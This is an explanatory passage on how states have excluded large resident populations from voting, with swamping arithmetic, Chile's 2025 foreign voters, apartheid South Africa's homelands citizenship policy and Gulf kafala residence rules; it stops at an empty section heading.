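# Excluding populations that would outnumber existing citizens

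## How new voters can outvote the old electorate

Most democracies let adult citizens vote in national elections, but not other residents. When those other residents are few, excluding them seldom changes who governs. In some countries they have been so numerous that letting them vote could have ended the existing voters' control, and this became a reason to exclude them. South Africa under apartheid, the Arab monarchies of the Gulf, and Latvia and Estonia after they regained independence from the Soviet Union in 1991 all excluded large resident populations from the electorate. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about digital minds (minds that run on computer hardware), since anyone able to copy such a mind could create a great many would-be voters.

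These cases follow roughly the same pattern. Some people live and work under a country's laws without a vote, and the existing voters (the incumbent electorate) or their rulers decide whether to give them one. In Luxembourg, for example, citizens voted in a 2015 referendum on whether foreigners who had lived there for more than ten years should vote in national elections. They rejected the proposal, according to a comparative text on the website of TEPJF, Mexico's federal electoral court. The foreigners concerned had no vote in the referendum. Incumbents in such cases fear swamping, or being regularly outvoted by the new voters.

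### Citizenship, residence and the franchise

Citizenship is legal membership of a state, which normally brings a passport and a secure right to live there. Residence means living in a country, whether for a season or for life. The franchise is the right to vote in public elections and the rules for who has it. Citizenship and the franchise usually go together, but a person can have one without the other.

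American women were citizens without votes for more than a century. After the Fourteenth Amendment wrote birthright citizenship into the U.S. Constitution in 1868, suffragists argued that it had also given women the vote, and hundreds of women tried to vote on that basis. The Supreme Court ended that campaign in 1875 with *Minor v. Happersett*. The judges agreed that women had always been citizens but held that voting was not necessarily one of a citizen's privileges. In the passage that the National Constitution Center reproduces, Chief Justice Morrison Waite treated the point as settled by nearly ninety years of practice.

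The United Arab Emirates still separates citizenship from the right to vote. Half of the 40 members of its Federal National Council are elected, and the ruler of each emirate selects the citizens who may take part, according to *Electoral system for national legislature* by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that studies elections. The lists of selected citizens held 398,879 names in 2023, up from 337,738 in 2019, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE FNC elections 2023* (2023).

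Voters without citizenship are rarer, at least in national elections. *Two paths towards the exceptional extension of national voting rights* counts only five countries that have opened elections at every level to resident foreigners in general: Uruguay, New Zealand, Chile, Malawi and Ecuador. Uruguay requires fifteen years' residence. New Zealand requires twelve continuous months at some point in a person's life, and its electoral authority, in Vote NZ's *Are you eligible to enrol and vote?*, counts as a resident anyone who lives there lawfully and does not have to leave by a set date. Britain lets resident Irish and Commonwealth citizens vote, but not other foreigners. Some countries open only local elections to non-citizens, sometimes with conditions. Human Rights Watch recorded that in 1993 Estonia let non-citizens with five years' residence vote for local councils but not stand for them.

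A government can therefore keep a population from voting in two ways. It can deny the vote to people it recognises as citizens, or it can limit the vote to citizens and control who becomes one. Under the second method, every citizen can have an equal vote even if most adults in a town can't vote. Rules that seem unrelated to elections then help determine who can vote, especially the rules of naturalisation, the procedure by which non-citizen residents become citizens.

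### The arithmetic

Whether newcomers would actually outvote the incumbents depends on three quantities for each group: how many people it has, what share of them turn out, and how lopsidedly they vote. Call the number of newcomers E and the number of incumbents C. A group's margin is the gap between its majority and minority shares, so a group that splits 60–40 has a margin of 20 points. If the two groups lean opposite ways on a question with two answers, the newcomers reverse the incumbents' decision when

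E × newcomers' turnout × newcomers' margin > C × incumbents' turnout × incumbents' margin.

Each side of the inequality is a number of net votes, meaning the votes left over after a group's internal disagreements cancel out.

The margin also measures bloc cohesion, or how far the members of a group vote the same way. The idea comes from the study of parliaments. Stuart Rice devised an index of cohesion for recorded votes, and Janda's *Political Parties* defines it as the difference between a party's yes and no votes, expressed as a percentage of their total. A party that splits evenly scores zero and a unanimous one scores 100. The same calculation works for any group of voters.

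An invented country has an existing electorate of 1,000,000, of whom 70% vote, splitting 60–40. The larger side wins by 140,000 votes, 420,000 to 280,000. The country then admits newcomers who lean toward the losing side and turn out at 50%.

| Newcomers | How they split | Their net votes | The incumbents' decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400,000 | 80–20 | 120,000 | stands |
| 400,000 | 90–10 | 160,000 | falls |
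| 1,500,000 | 55–45 | 75,000 | stands |

A numerical majority is neither necessary nor sufficient for newcomers to swamp the incumbents. The 1,500,000 newcomers outnumber the incumbents three to two and cast more ballots, but still lose. The 400,000 newcomers make up less than a third of the enlarged electorate, but can win if more than 85 percent of them vote the same way.

When the 400,000 split 90–10, the winning side has 460,000 votes. The newcomers changed the result, but most of those votes, 280,000, come from incumbents who had been losing until then. The incumbent majority has lost its power over its own minority, which is much less alarming than the word "swamping" suggests.

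But if all 700,000 incumbents who turn out vote the same way, newcomers with 50% turnout need more than 1,400,000 people to beat them, even if the newcomers are unanimous too. At equal turnout, newcomers can defeat a unanimous electorate only if they outnumber it. So raw numbers matter most on questions where existing voters have a common stake, such as a privilege they would all lose.

Turnout usually favours the incumbents. McMillan writes in *National Voting Rights for Permanent Residents* that limited data from New Zealand suggest permanent residents vote much less often than citizens, and she thinks they are unlikely to have undue influence. At the turnouts in the invented example, it takes 1.4 newcomers to match the voting weight of one incumbent, before accounting for any difference in how cohesively each group votes.

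The formula also assumes that the incumbents' behaviour is fixed, but it may change. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller 2020) points out that admitting a minority may leave the old majority voting exactly as before, and at worst the majority hardens its position in response. If the incumbents in the example harden only slightly, from 60–40 to 65–35, their net vote rises from 140,000 to 210,000, and the 400,000 newcomers can no longer win even if they are unanimous.

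### Chile's foreign voters

We can apply the formula to Chile's presidential run-off of December 2025. *Migrant suffrage under fire in Chile* (Mussa, 2025) reported that foreigners could vote after five years' residence and that 886,190 were eligible in that election cycle. According to El Ciudadano's *German Media Highlights Chile as One of the Few Countries*, the German broadcaster DW said that these voters made up 5.6% of the roll, that most of them supported the right, and that they could be crucial in a tight run-off.

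José Antonio Kast, the far-right candidate, beat Jeannette Jara of the governing coalition in the run-off by 58.2% to 41.8%, on a turnout of 84.1% (International IDEA, 2025). With nearly 16 million people on the roll, his lead was roughly two million votes. Even if every eligible foreigner had voted for Kast, he would still have led by more than a million among citizens. If DW was right, the foreign voters leaned the same way as the majority of citizens, so they did not overturn the citizens' choice.

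Foreign voters could have decided a closer race. If they had turned out at the national rate and split 70–30, they would have supplied about 300,000 net votes, enough to overturn a lead of up to about 2.4 points among citizens. Presidential elections are sometimes that close, so DW's warning was reasonable as a claim about close races.

By then Chile had already changed the rule for later elections. From 2026, under Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.773* (2025), a constitutional reform, foreigners need more than ten uninterrupted years of residence to vote. The count starts only when they obtain a permanent residence permit, and they may not spend more than 90 days abroad in any twelve months. The reform also calls for a law to fine citizens who fail to vote, but contains no such provision for foreigners. In the formula, the reform reduces E and probably also widens the turnout gap.

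María Fernanda Stang, a migration researcher whom Mussa interviewed, said the Chilean left tried to take the vote from migrants because it presumed that Venezuelan immigrants, having left Nicolás Maduro's government behind, would vote for the right. That probably explains the restriction in part, but another of Mussa's interviewees complained that politicians across the spectrum had taken it up, and electoral advantage cannot explain why the right would give up voters who favoured it.

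Swamping means that newcomers regularly outvote existing voters, so a single close run-off decided by foreigners would not be enough. The newcomers have to vote together on many questions, and against most existing voters each time. A group may vote almost as one on the language of schooling but split over taxes much as everyone else does. It would then outvote existing voters on schools but leave tax policy about where it was.

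### The boundary problem

Before a democracy can vote on anything, some rule has to settle who may vote. If the people are to choose that rule democratically, another rule must first settle who may vote on it, and the same problem recurs endlessly. As Miller says, a democracy cannot constitute itself. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, the question of who may decide who belongs to the people that decides. The name comes from Frederick Whelan's work of 1983, and Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, quotes Robert Dahl's 1970 complaint that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected it. Luxembourg's referendum illustrates the problem, because somebody had to choose beforehand who could vote in it. Only citizens voted, and they kept the franchise for citizens. A vote of all long-term residents might have gone the other way, and each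 result would have been democratic by the standard of the electorate that produced it.

### Which of the excluded were majorities

In South Africa the white electorate excluded the Black majority, and from 1970 the government assigned Black people citizenship in ethnic territories called homelands. The Gulf monarchies admit very large numbers of foreign workers, but only temporarily, under a system called kafala that ties a migrant's residence permit to a sponsor, usually the employer. Latvia and Estonia restored citizenship to people who had held it before the Soviet annexation of 1940 and to their descendants, so most Soviet-era settlers had to apply for naturalisation.

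Black South Africans were a large majority. In the Gulf, foreigners outnumber citizens in some countries but not others. De Bel-Air (2025) estimated in *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries* that foreigners made up 88% of the population of Qatar and 87% of that of the Emirates in 2022; neither state publishes the figure. According to official statistics for 2024, collected in *GCC* by the Gulf migration research programme GLMM, foreigners made up 67.9% of the population in Kuwait and 53.4% in Bahrain, but only 44.4% in Saudi Arabia and 43.2% in Oman.

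The Baltic non-citizens were a large minority. Estonia's law of February 1992 kept about 40% of residents from voting in that September's election, according to *Russians in Estonia*, a report by the CSCE, a US government commission that monitors human rights in Europe. In Latvia, non-citizens made up almost 30% of the population in 1996 and 8.7% at the start of 2026, according to the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In Estonia, people of undetermined citizenship, the country's term for the group, had fallen to 4.3% of residents by the same date, though another 5.5% held Russian citizenship, according to Statistics Estonia's *1,360,745 people* (2026).

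Putting these shares into the formula shows how much cohesion each population would have needed. The calculation assumes equal turnout and counts children on both sides, so it is only a rough guide.

| Excluded residents | Share of population | Margin needed if citizens split 60–40 | Margin needed if citizens are unanimous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qatar, 2022 | 88% | 3 points | 14 points |
| Emirates, 2022 | 87% | 3 points | 15 points |
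| Kuwait, 2024 | 67.9% | 9 points | 47 points |
| Bahrain, 2024 | 53.4% | 17 points | 87 points |
| Saudi Arabia, 2024 | 44.4% | 25 points | cannot win |
| Oman, 2024 | 43.2% | 26 points | cannot win |
| Estonia, 1992 | about 40% | 30 points | cannot win |
| Latvia, 1996 | almost 30% | 47 points | cannot win |

Whether new voters could outvote existing citizens is a hypothetical question in the Gulf, where rulers hold most of the power and citizens' votes decide little, but it was a practical one in the Baltic states. In Estonia, non-citizens who split 65–35 could have offset citizens who split 60–40 the other way, but they could not have won a national vote against citizens who all voted together.

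The formula gave different results for town elections, because it applies separately to each electorate and Soviet-era settlers lived close together. Non-citizens outnumbered citizens only in some towns. When Estonia's parliament narrowed the local franchise in 2025, the council of Kohtla-Järve, in the northeast, protested that nearly half of the town's residents would lose their vote, according to ERR News' *Top court*. Figures for ethnicity differ from figures for citizenship, though the two are easy to confuse. Ethnic Estonians had become a minority in the capital, Tallinn, and in the northeastern region of Ida-Viru during the Soviet period, as Rait Maruste writes in Verfassungsblog's *Narrowing the Estonian Electorate* (2025), but many of their Russian-speaking neighbours have since become citizens and vote in every election.

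## Apartheid South Africa: assigning the Black majority to other states

White South Africans made up about 21% of the population in the censuses of 1911, 1936 and 1951, and Africans between 67% and 69%. Most other people were Indian or Coloured, the official term for people of mixed descent. The statutes called Africans Natives, later Bantu and finally Blacks. *South Africa's Black Homelands* (Geldenhuys, 1981) reported that the white share had fallen to 16.2% by 1978, against 71.8% for Africans, and cited a projection of 11.3% for 2020. If everyone had been able to vote in 1978 and turnout had been equal, a 62–38 majority among Africans would have outweighed a unanimous white vote for the other side.

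Up to the 1950s, white governments took the vote from people of colour but let them keep their South African citizenship. From 1970, they also tried to make every African a citizen of another state.

### The Cape's property test

The Cape Colony's first franchise was open to men of every race. *The Origins of the Cape Franchise Qualifications of 1853* (2009) reports that a man qualified if he had occupied property worth £25 for twelve months, or earned a salary of £50, or £25 with board and lodging. Many people at the time thought these requirements low.

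As the colony expanded eastward, more Africans qualified to vote, and white politicians began to change the tests. Under an 1887 act, a share in land that a tribe occupied in common no longer counted as property (*Responsible government in the Dominions (Vol. 1)*). Visser (2022), in *African Resistance to the 1887 Parliamentary Voters' Registration Act*, traces the pressure for such laws mainly to the Afrikaner Bond, a party of Afrikaner farmers that was prejudiced against Africans and believed their votes kept many English-speaking politicians in parliament. *Black Disenfranchisement in the Cape Colony, c.1887–1909* (2021) matched surnames across the voters' rolls and found that about 3,000 Africans lost the vote because of the act, compared with the 30,000 that historians used to report.

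Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate who was then prime minister, went further with the Franchise and Ballot Act of 1892, which raised the property qualification from £25 to £75 and added a literacy test. Most Black and Coloured men earned too little to qualify by salary, so they depended on the property test. The Glen Grey Act of 1894 created a form of African landholding in certain eastern districts that did not count toward the qualification, whatever the land was worth. De Kadt and Wehner (2023), in *Cecil Rhodes distorted politics in South Africa long before apartheid*, estimate that 10,000 to 15,000 mostly Black and mixed-race voters lost the franchise between 1891 and 1903. They say there would have been 50 to 75% more voters of colour without the two acts.

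Those figures imply about 20,000 voters of colour on the 1903 roll of 135,457, or 15%. Adding back the 15,000 missing voters would have raised the share to about 23%, so white voters would have kept their majority on the Cape roll even without Rhodes's laws. But voters of colour could decide contests between white candidates, and de Kadt and Wehner calculate that the missing voters could have been pivotal in 42% of the races in 1904. The early restrictions make more sense as one white party's attack on another's supporters than as a defence against being outnumbered.

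The restrictions also affected some white men. *The Tools of Racial Disenfranchisement*, which analyses every voter on the 1903 roll, found that the property test removed the most voters but was less precise than other tools. A law that never mentions race has to rely on something correlated with race, such as wages or land tenure, and there is always some overlap between racial groups on these measures.

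### Removing Africans and then Coloureds from the common roll

In 1910 the Cape joined three other colonies in the Union of South Africa. Each kept its own franchise; the Transvaal and the Orange Free State allowed only white men to vote, and Natal had very few voters of colour. According to *Responsible government in the Dominions (Vol. 2)*, no law could disqualify Cape voters for their race or colour alone under the Union's constitution unless two-thirds of all members of both houses, sitting together, voted for it.

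Parliament could still dilute the votes of people of colour in the Cape by simple majority. In 1930 it enfranchised white women throughout the Union, but no other women. In 1931 it abolished the property and literacy tests for white men. Nobody lost the vote, but if voters of colour had still been 15% of the Cape roll, doubling the number of white voters would have cut their share to 8%, even before counting the poor white men added in 1931.

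The suffrage movement had debated seeking the vote for all women, but its white members chose to campaign only for white women. Perrin (2023) argues that this choice made them more appealing to the government and let the government use them against African voters. African politicians could do little to object on women's behalf. The African National Congress (ANC), founded in 1912, was preoccupied with defending the vote that African men already had in the Cape, according to South African History Online, and most Black politicians thought any extension of the franchise was unachievable.

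In 1936 Parliament voted 169 to 11 to take Africans off the Cape's common voters' roll, giving Prime Minister J.B.M. Hertzog the two-thirds majority he needed. The Representation of Natives Act put them on a separate roll, on which they elected three white members to the lower house. The Act also set up a Natives Representative Council, which could only advise. According to *Apartheid and the Bantustans* (Evans, 2025), its members came to call it a "toy telephone". The council suspended its work in 1946.

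By then very few Africans met the Cape's tests. The government probably removed them because it expected their numbers to grow. The tests set a standard but no maximum number, so better schooling and higher wages would have kept adding African voters. Hertzog's victory also made things harder for later governments. Rich's *African politics and the Cape African franchise, 1926-1936* describes how the fight to save the vote helped shift African politics from tribal loyalties to national ones.

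Coloured men in the Cape remained on the common roll. The National Party came to power in 1948 on the slogan of apartheid ("separateness"), with a narrow majority of seats, and most Coloured voters supported its opponents. In 1951 the government passed an act moving Coloured voters to a separate roll with four white representatives. It used simple majorities in the two houses, arguing that the two-thirds rule had lapsed when Britain recognised the Union's full sovereignty in 1931. The Appellate Division, then the country's highest court, unanimously rejected this argument in March 1952 and held the act invalid. Parliament then passed a law making its own members a "High Court of Parliament" that could overrule the judges, but the judges struck down that law too.

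After winning the 1953 election, the government tried and failed to get the two-thirds majority in joint sittings that it needed to take Coloured voters off the common roll. In 1955 it got around this requirement by using a simple majority to enlarge the Senate from 48 members to 89 and change how senators were selected, which gave its own party 77 of the seats. It also raised the number of judges who would hear a challenge to such a law to eleven. The enlarged Parliament took Coloured voters off the common roll in 1956, and the enlarged court upheld the act with one dissent.

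De Kadt and Wehner date the end of non-white voting rights to the mid-1950s. That is correct for the common roll, but Africans had separate white representatives until 1960, and Coloured voters had theirs until the end of the 1960s.

### From reserves to homelands

With the common roll now all white, the government had to explain why most of the population could not vote in its own country. It said Africans belonged to several nations, each with its own homeland. Critics called these homelands bantustans.

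The territories began as rural reserves. The Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Africans from buying land outside them, and a second act in 1936 provided for enlarging them to 13.7% of the country. In 1951 the Bantu Authorities Act strengthened the rule of government-backed chiefs there. H.F. Verwoerd, the minister responsible, said at the time that self-government could not mean cutting "large slices out of South Africa" to make independent states.

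By 1959 Verwoerd was prime minister and had changed his mind. His Promotion of Bantu Self-government Act divided Africans into eight "national units" (later ten homelands), each to develop its own government. The act also repealed the Representation of Natives Act, abolishing the Africans' three seats in the lower house. South African History Online's *Verwoerd's Grim Plot*, a critique written while the bill was before Parliament, called its title misleading because the bill began by ending the little representation Africans had.

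Verwoerd explained the change to Parliament in April 1961, saying that the government would have preferred not to fragment the country but that foreign pressure left it no choice. He described separate states as a way of "buying for the white man his freedom" and his right to dominate in his own country (Hansard, quoted in Dugard 1980, *South Africa's "Independent" Homelands*). According to Evans, a more immediate cause was that Britain was moving its neighbouring territories of Basutoland, Bechuanaland and Swaziland toward self-government, and the South African government hurried to present the homelands as the same thing. The comparison was weak, because people in the British territories had never been South African nationals.

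Ministers also spoke openly about numbers. Verwoerd's predecessor, J.G. Strijdom, had defended the franchise laws as necessary to keep "the power to govern the country in the hands of the White man". Verwoerd said in 1959 that leadership in a democracy depends on "force of numbers", and concluded that there must be a part of South Africa where Africans would not be the majority. Geldenhuys, who collects these statements, calls white control the primary and enduring aim of every government since 1910.

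Verwoerd at first planned to reduce the number of Africans in the cities by restricting their movement and drawing them back with jobs near the homelands. His successor, B.J. Vorster, conceded by the end of the 1960s that this had failed. In 1969 Vorster said that the decisive factor was where people had a political say, not how many of them there were. By this reasoning, an African could live and work in Johannesburg for life as long as he voted somewhere else.

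### Citizenship by language and descent

The Bantu Homelands Citizenship Act of 1970 put Vorster's idea into law. Every African who was not already a citizen of a self-governing territory became a citizen of the homeland to which they were linked by birth, residence or cultural affiliation. For the time being, they also remained South African nationals.

A Black South African lost his South African nationality when the homeland assigned to him became independent, as Transkei did in 1976, Bophuthatswana in 1977, Venda in 1979 and Ciskei in 1981. Section 6 of each of the first three statutes, which Dugard reproduces, provided that everyone in the categories of an attached schedule became a citizen of the new state and "shall cease to be a South African citizen". Transkei's schedule began with people who were already its citizens under earlier law, which included every Xhosa-speaking African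 in South Africa who did not belong to another homeland. It also covered children of citizens, including many born elsewhere. Two catch-all categories covered people not yet attached to any homeland: anyone who spoke a language of Transkei's Xhosa or Sotho population, or any dialect of it, and anyone related to such people or "culturally or otherwise associated" with them.

The schedule covered even people who did not live in Transkei and had never been there. It did not mention race, so its literal terms also covered a white farmer who spoke Xhosa. But Dugard knew of no white, Coloured or Asian person who had lost nationality under any of the three acts.

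Belinda Magubane, interviewed by the magazine Learn and Teach, was born in Cape Town and had always lived there. She became a foreigner on 4 December 1981 because she spoke Xhosa and her parents had been born in a Ciskei village. Many others, like her, lived outside the homeland to which they were assigned. Official estimates reported by Geldenhuys show that in 1978 only 57% of the people assigned to Transkei lived there. The figure was 40.2% for Bophuthatswana and 5.3% for QwaQwa, a small homeland that never became independent.

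The statutes preserved the existing rights of people already living in South Africa, "except as regards citizenship". But under a 1978 amendment, children born after independence counted as foreigners when officials decided who could stay in an urban area. Denationalised adults could also be deported, and in August 1978 the government deported Pindile Mfeti, a trade unionist, to Transkei "in the public interest". They could not regain South African nationality through ordinary naturalisation, which required that a person be likely to assimilate with the country's European inhabitants. They could regain it by taking the citizenship of a homeland that was not yet independent, and 1,474 people had done so by the end of 1979. The government intended the recovered nationality to last only until that homeland also became independent.

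Estimates of how many people lost their citizenship vary. Dugard counted some seven million for Transkei, Bophuthatswana and Venda. Learn and Teach gives eight million for all four states, and *Population controls intensified* gives nine million. Peace Accords Matrix's *Citizenship Reform* gives almost seven million for all four, which looks too low because Dugard counted about that many for the first three alone. Eight or nine million is more plausible.

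### The intended arithmetic

C.P. Mulder, the minister in charge of African affairs, told Parliament in February 1978 that once the policy reached its conclusion, "there will be not one black man with South African citizenship". He said Parliament would then have no moral obligation to accommodate Africans politically.

Geldenhuys gives 1978 populations of about 4.4 million whites and 19.6 million Africans, and the percentages imply about 3.3 million Coloureds and Indians. The table leaves the assigned populations out of the count of citizens, wherever those people lived, to show how the policy would have changed the citizenry.

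| Who counts as a citizen | Total | White share | African share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 27.3 million | 16% | 72% |
| Everyone except those assigned to Transkei, Bophuthatswana and Venda | 20.5 million | 22% | 62% |
| Everyone except Africans | 7.7 million | 57% | none |

The plan would have made the white minority a majority of citizens even if no one moved, but only once nearly every homeland had accepted independence. After three homelands became independent, Africans were still well over half of the remaining citizens, and subtracting the nine million people assigned to all four independent homelands gives a similar result. KwaZulu's acceptance mattered most because it had one of the largest assigned populations.

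Most homeland leaders refused independence. By 1981, the chief ministers of KwaZulu, Lebowa, Gazankulu, KaNgwane and QwaQwa had all publicly rejected it. The South African government had given these men their offices, and those offices let them block its plan to reduce the number of Black citizens by making the homelands independent.

White critics in Parliament had a different objection. In the early 1960s the United Party, then the main opposition, warned that workers would still be living in the white areas after they were made foreigners. Etienne Malan, one of its members, said that these citizens of foreign states would outnumber whites there and form a fifth column, striking on orders from homeland capitals. Verwoerd replied that he preferred a smaller white state, able to fight for its survival, to a larger multiracial one already surrendered to African rule. His answer assumed that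 most people living in the smaller state would be white, but they never were.

### The three-chamber parliament of 1983

Coloureds and Indians had no homelands, and by 1980 the government planned to give them some place in central politics. The table shows why it did not restore them to the common roll. Whites would have been 57% of the citizens left after the removal of Africans. If Coloureds and Indians had voted together, at the same turnout as whites, they could have won any vote in which fewer than about 88% of whites opposed them.

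The 1983 constitution avoided this risk with three chambers, each elected by one group on its own voter roll. The white House of Assembly had 178 seats, the Coloured House of Representatives 85 and the Indian House of Delegates 45, a ratio of roughly 4:2:1. That ratio gave whites four-sevenths (57%) of the seats, almost exactly their share of the non-African population.

The fixed ratio mattered most in choosing the president. An electoral college of 50 white, 25 Coloured and 13 Indian members elected the president, and the majority party in the white chamber picked all 50 white members. That party could therefore elect its candidate even if all the other members voted together. Each chamber handled its group's "own affairs", such as schools. Other laws went to all three chambers, and a President's Council decided when they disagreed. The white majority party and the president it had elected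 filled most of the council's seats.

Africans had no chamber. At the same ratio of seats to people, an African chamber would have had about 18 seats for every four white ones, and no formula based on population could have kept whites in control. The government justified the exclusion by saying that Africans already had their political rights in the homelands. Dugard had seen the same reasoning in the first version of the President's Council, an advisory body created in 1980 that admitted whites, Coloureds, Indians and Chinese but no Africans. He took their exclusion to mean that Africans could still exercise their political rights only through the homelands, even though the government had begun to accept that many of them lived permanently in the cities.

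White voters approved the constitution by about two to one in a referendum in November 1983. Most eligible Coloureds and Indians stayed away from the first elections to their chambers the following year.

### Why the device failed

The economy depended on the people the policy was meant to remove. Verwoerd had predicted that African migration to the cities would reverse in about 1978. According to Geldenhuys, about 9.8 million Africans lived outside the homelands that year, more than twice the number of whites. The homelands' labour force grew by about 100,000 a year between 1972 and 1975, but only 28% of the new workers found jobs there. By 1978, more than a million homeland workers were migrants in the rest of South Africa, and several hundred thousand others commuted across the boundary daily.

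Evans reports that the government relocated an estimated 2.5 million people to the homelands or their fringes between 1960 and 1980. Most came from white-owned farms, and many of the others were women, children and old people expelled from towns because employers had no use for them. QwaQwa's population rose from 24,000 in 1970 to 400,000 in 1982. Many of the new settlements had no running water or clinics when people arrived, and malnutrition was widespread. Workers kept going back to the cities to earn wages.

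Historians disagree about which white interests shaped this system. Harold Wolpe argued in the 1970s that the reserves existed mainly to supply the mines with cheap labour, since workers whose families farmed there could survive on less pay. Evans finds the farmers' lobby more important, which wanted protection from competition for workers and later the removal of African tenants. On either account, making African workers foreigners was an attempt to supply white employers with labour while keeping Africans out of the electorate, as white voters wanted.

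The attempt relied on other countries agreeing that the workers were foreigners. South Africa trained Transkeian diplomats for posts in Western capitals before Transkei's independence in 1976. That October the UN General Assembly voted 134 to none, with the United States abstaining, for resolution 31/6 A, which condemned the independence as invalid and called on all governments to refuse recognition. No state except South Africa ever recognised Transkei or the other three. Their citizens had lost one nationality and received another that foreign governments did not recognise, which made them stateless in practice.

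Dugard thinks other states might have recognised the homelands if Pretoria had let people choose their nationality or keep both. Compulsory denationalisation revealed the policy's purpose. But the government could not offer dual nationality, because it would have left Africans as the majority of South Africa's citizens, which the policy was meant to prevent. Dugard's explanation is probably incomplete, since the General Assembly had already told members in 1973 and 1975 not to recognise any homeland. Evans warns against treating the failure to win recognition as inevitable, because British and American leaders refused for years to rule it out.

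Elections also failed to win over the people assigned to the homelands. Bophuthatswana had 2.2 million assigned citizens, including children, but only 375,000 registered to vote before its independence, and half of those voted. In Venda the opposition won 31 of the 42 elected seats in 1978, but the chief minister stayed in office with the support of nominated chiefs. Armed revolts against government-backed chiefs had broken out in Sekhukhuneland in 1958 and in Pondoland in 1960. Evans describes how the government later banished activists to the homelands and expanded schooling there, both of which helped politicise a new generation.

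The 1983 constitution provoked more opposition to the government. Civic, church and student groups formed a national alliance, the United Democratic Front, to campaign against it. On 3 September 1984, the day the constitution took effect, residents of the Vaal townships south of Johannesburg rose in protest against rent increases and the local councils that had imposed them. The unrest spread across the country and lasted for years.

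In 1986 the government repealed the controls on African movement to the cities and passed the Restoration of South African Citizenship Act. According to a summary of apartheid laws on the broadcaster SABC's site, the act covered citizens of the four states who had been born in South Africa before their homeland's independence, or who lived in South Africa permanently. This left out most residents of the four territories, and *Population controls intensified* notes that only a small number of people got their citizenship back. Regaining citizenship did not give them the vote, because Africans still had no chamber in Parliament. Parliament restored citizenship to the rest of the denationalised population in December 1993, as part of the negotiated settlement and in time for the first election open to all.

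## The Gulf states: keeping a resident majority temporary

The Gulf monarchies recruit workers who are already citizens of other countries, so they don't have to create foreign states for them to belong to, as South Africa's government did. They let most of these workers stay only while they have a job. Six monarchies form the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. About 31 million foreigners lived there in 2022, almost 55% of the combined population, according to De Bel-Air. Very few will ever become citizens, however long they stay.

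### Where foreigners are the majority

Foreigners outnumber citizens in four of the six states.

| State | Date | Citizens | Foreign residents | Foreign share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qatar | mid-2022 (estimate) | 0.35 million | 2.53 million | 88% |
| Emirates | mid-2022 (estimate) | 1.33 million | 8.96 million | 87% |
| Kuwait | June 2026 | 1.56 million | 3.74 million | 70% |
| Bahrain | mid-2024 | 0.74 million | 0.85 million | 53% |
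| Saudi Arabia | mid-2024 | 19.6 million | 15.7 million | 44% |
| Oman | December 2025 | 3.04 million | 2.32 million | 43% |

The Kuwaiti figures come from the state's population register, as reported in Madhyamam's *Indians remain Kuwait’s largest expatriate community as population reaches 5.31 million*. The Omani figures come from the national statistics office, as reported in Muscat Daily's *Population grows 1.7% to 5.36mn in 2025* (2026). GLMM collected the Bahraini and Saudi figures from official sources and estimated those for Qatar and the Emirates. Its Emirati estimate starts from an official figure for 2010, then adds births and subtracts deaths among citizens. GLMM's *National populations in the six GCC states* explains that the estimate stops at 2022 because the federal statistics website has no births and deaths by nationality for later years.

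These shares include children, who could not vote anyway, and most foreigners in the Gulf are working adults. Saudi Arabia had 14.1 million foreign workers in the second quarter of 2025, according to Argaam's *Saudi workforce rises to 18.2M in Q2 2025*, and roughly 20 million citizens of all ages. Adult citizens would outnumber those workers only if more than about 70% of citizens were adults. That is unlikely if Saudi citizens are about as young as Kuwaitis, since TRENDS MENA reported during the pandemic that over a third of Kuwaitis were under 15. Foreigners are therefore probably a majority of adults in Saudi Arabia, though not of the whole population, and could outvote the citizens even if all citizens voted the same way.

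Foreigners also outnumber citizens in parts of Oman. In February 2026 the capital, Muscat, had 937,463 foreigners and 597,379 Omanis, according to Oman Observer's *A gradual increase in Omani workforce, a drop in expats* (2026).

But foreign residents have different home countries, languages and incomes. Kuwait has 1.06 million Indians, 670,000 Egyptians and 333,100 Bangladeshis, and no foreign nationality outnumbers Kuwaitis. If turnout were equal and citizens voted unanimously, about 71% of foreign voters would have to vote the other way to defeat them. Foreigners might agree that widely on the sponsorship rules, which affect nearly all of them, but it is hard to imagine on most other questions.

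### How a permit keeps residence temporary

An employer who wants to hire abroad first gets permission from the government, then usually works through recruitment agents in countries such as India, Nepal or Bangladesh. Many workers borrow money to pay the agents. The worker enters on a visa that names the employer as sponsor (*kafeel* in Arabic, hence the name kafala). The sponsor then obtains a residence permit for the worker, typically for one to three years, and must renew it each time it expires.

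When the job ends, the worker loses the basis for the permit and has a short time to find another sponsor or leave. Under the strictest form of kafala, workers needed their sponsor's consent to change jobs or leave the country. A sponsor could report a worker who walked out as an absconder, and the worker could then be arrested and deported. Employers thus had a power over workers' residence that immigration officials have in other countries.

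Low-paid workers usually can't bring their families, because governments set a minimum salary for sponsoring relatives. This is one reason Saudi Arabia has 12.1 million foreign men and boys but only 3.6 million foreign women and girls, by GLMM's count. The salary rule also limits how many children of foreigners grow up there.

A worker may renew a permit for decades without getting any closer to citizenship. Children born in the Gulf to foreign parents are foreigners, because citizenship passes through the father. A Kuwaiti mother can pass on her nationality only in limited circumstances, such as an irrevocable divorce or an unknown father, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. Otherwise her children take their father's nationality, and GLMM's *Kuwait* notes that they are stateless if he is. Long residence may make someone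 eligible for naturalisation but does not entitle them to it, because the emir must grant it by decree on the interior minister's recommendation.

This arrangement lets governments reduce the foreign population quickly. De Bel-Air reports that the number of foreigners in the GCC fell by 4% between 2017 and 2018, when several states deported people and raised permit fees. Kuwait's foreign population fell from 3.34 million in 2019 to 2.90 million in 2021, during the pandemic, while the number of citizens kept growing. A change of data source in 2021 may explain part of that 13% fall, but TRENDS MENA reported that job losses pushed thousands of foreign households out of the country. The foreign population recovered once employers started hiring again.

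The political theorist Michael Walzer considered this kind of rule over guest workers a form of tyranny, but it has kept workers out of the citizenry far more effectively than South Africa's homelands did. South Africa was trying to make foreigners of people in their own country, while most Gulf workers are already citizens of India, Egypt or the Philippines, whose governments issue their passports and let them return.

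### Residents without another country

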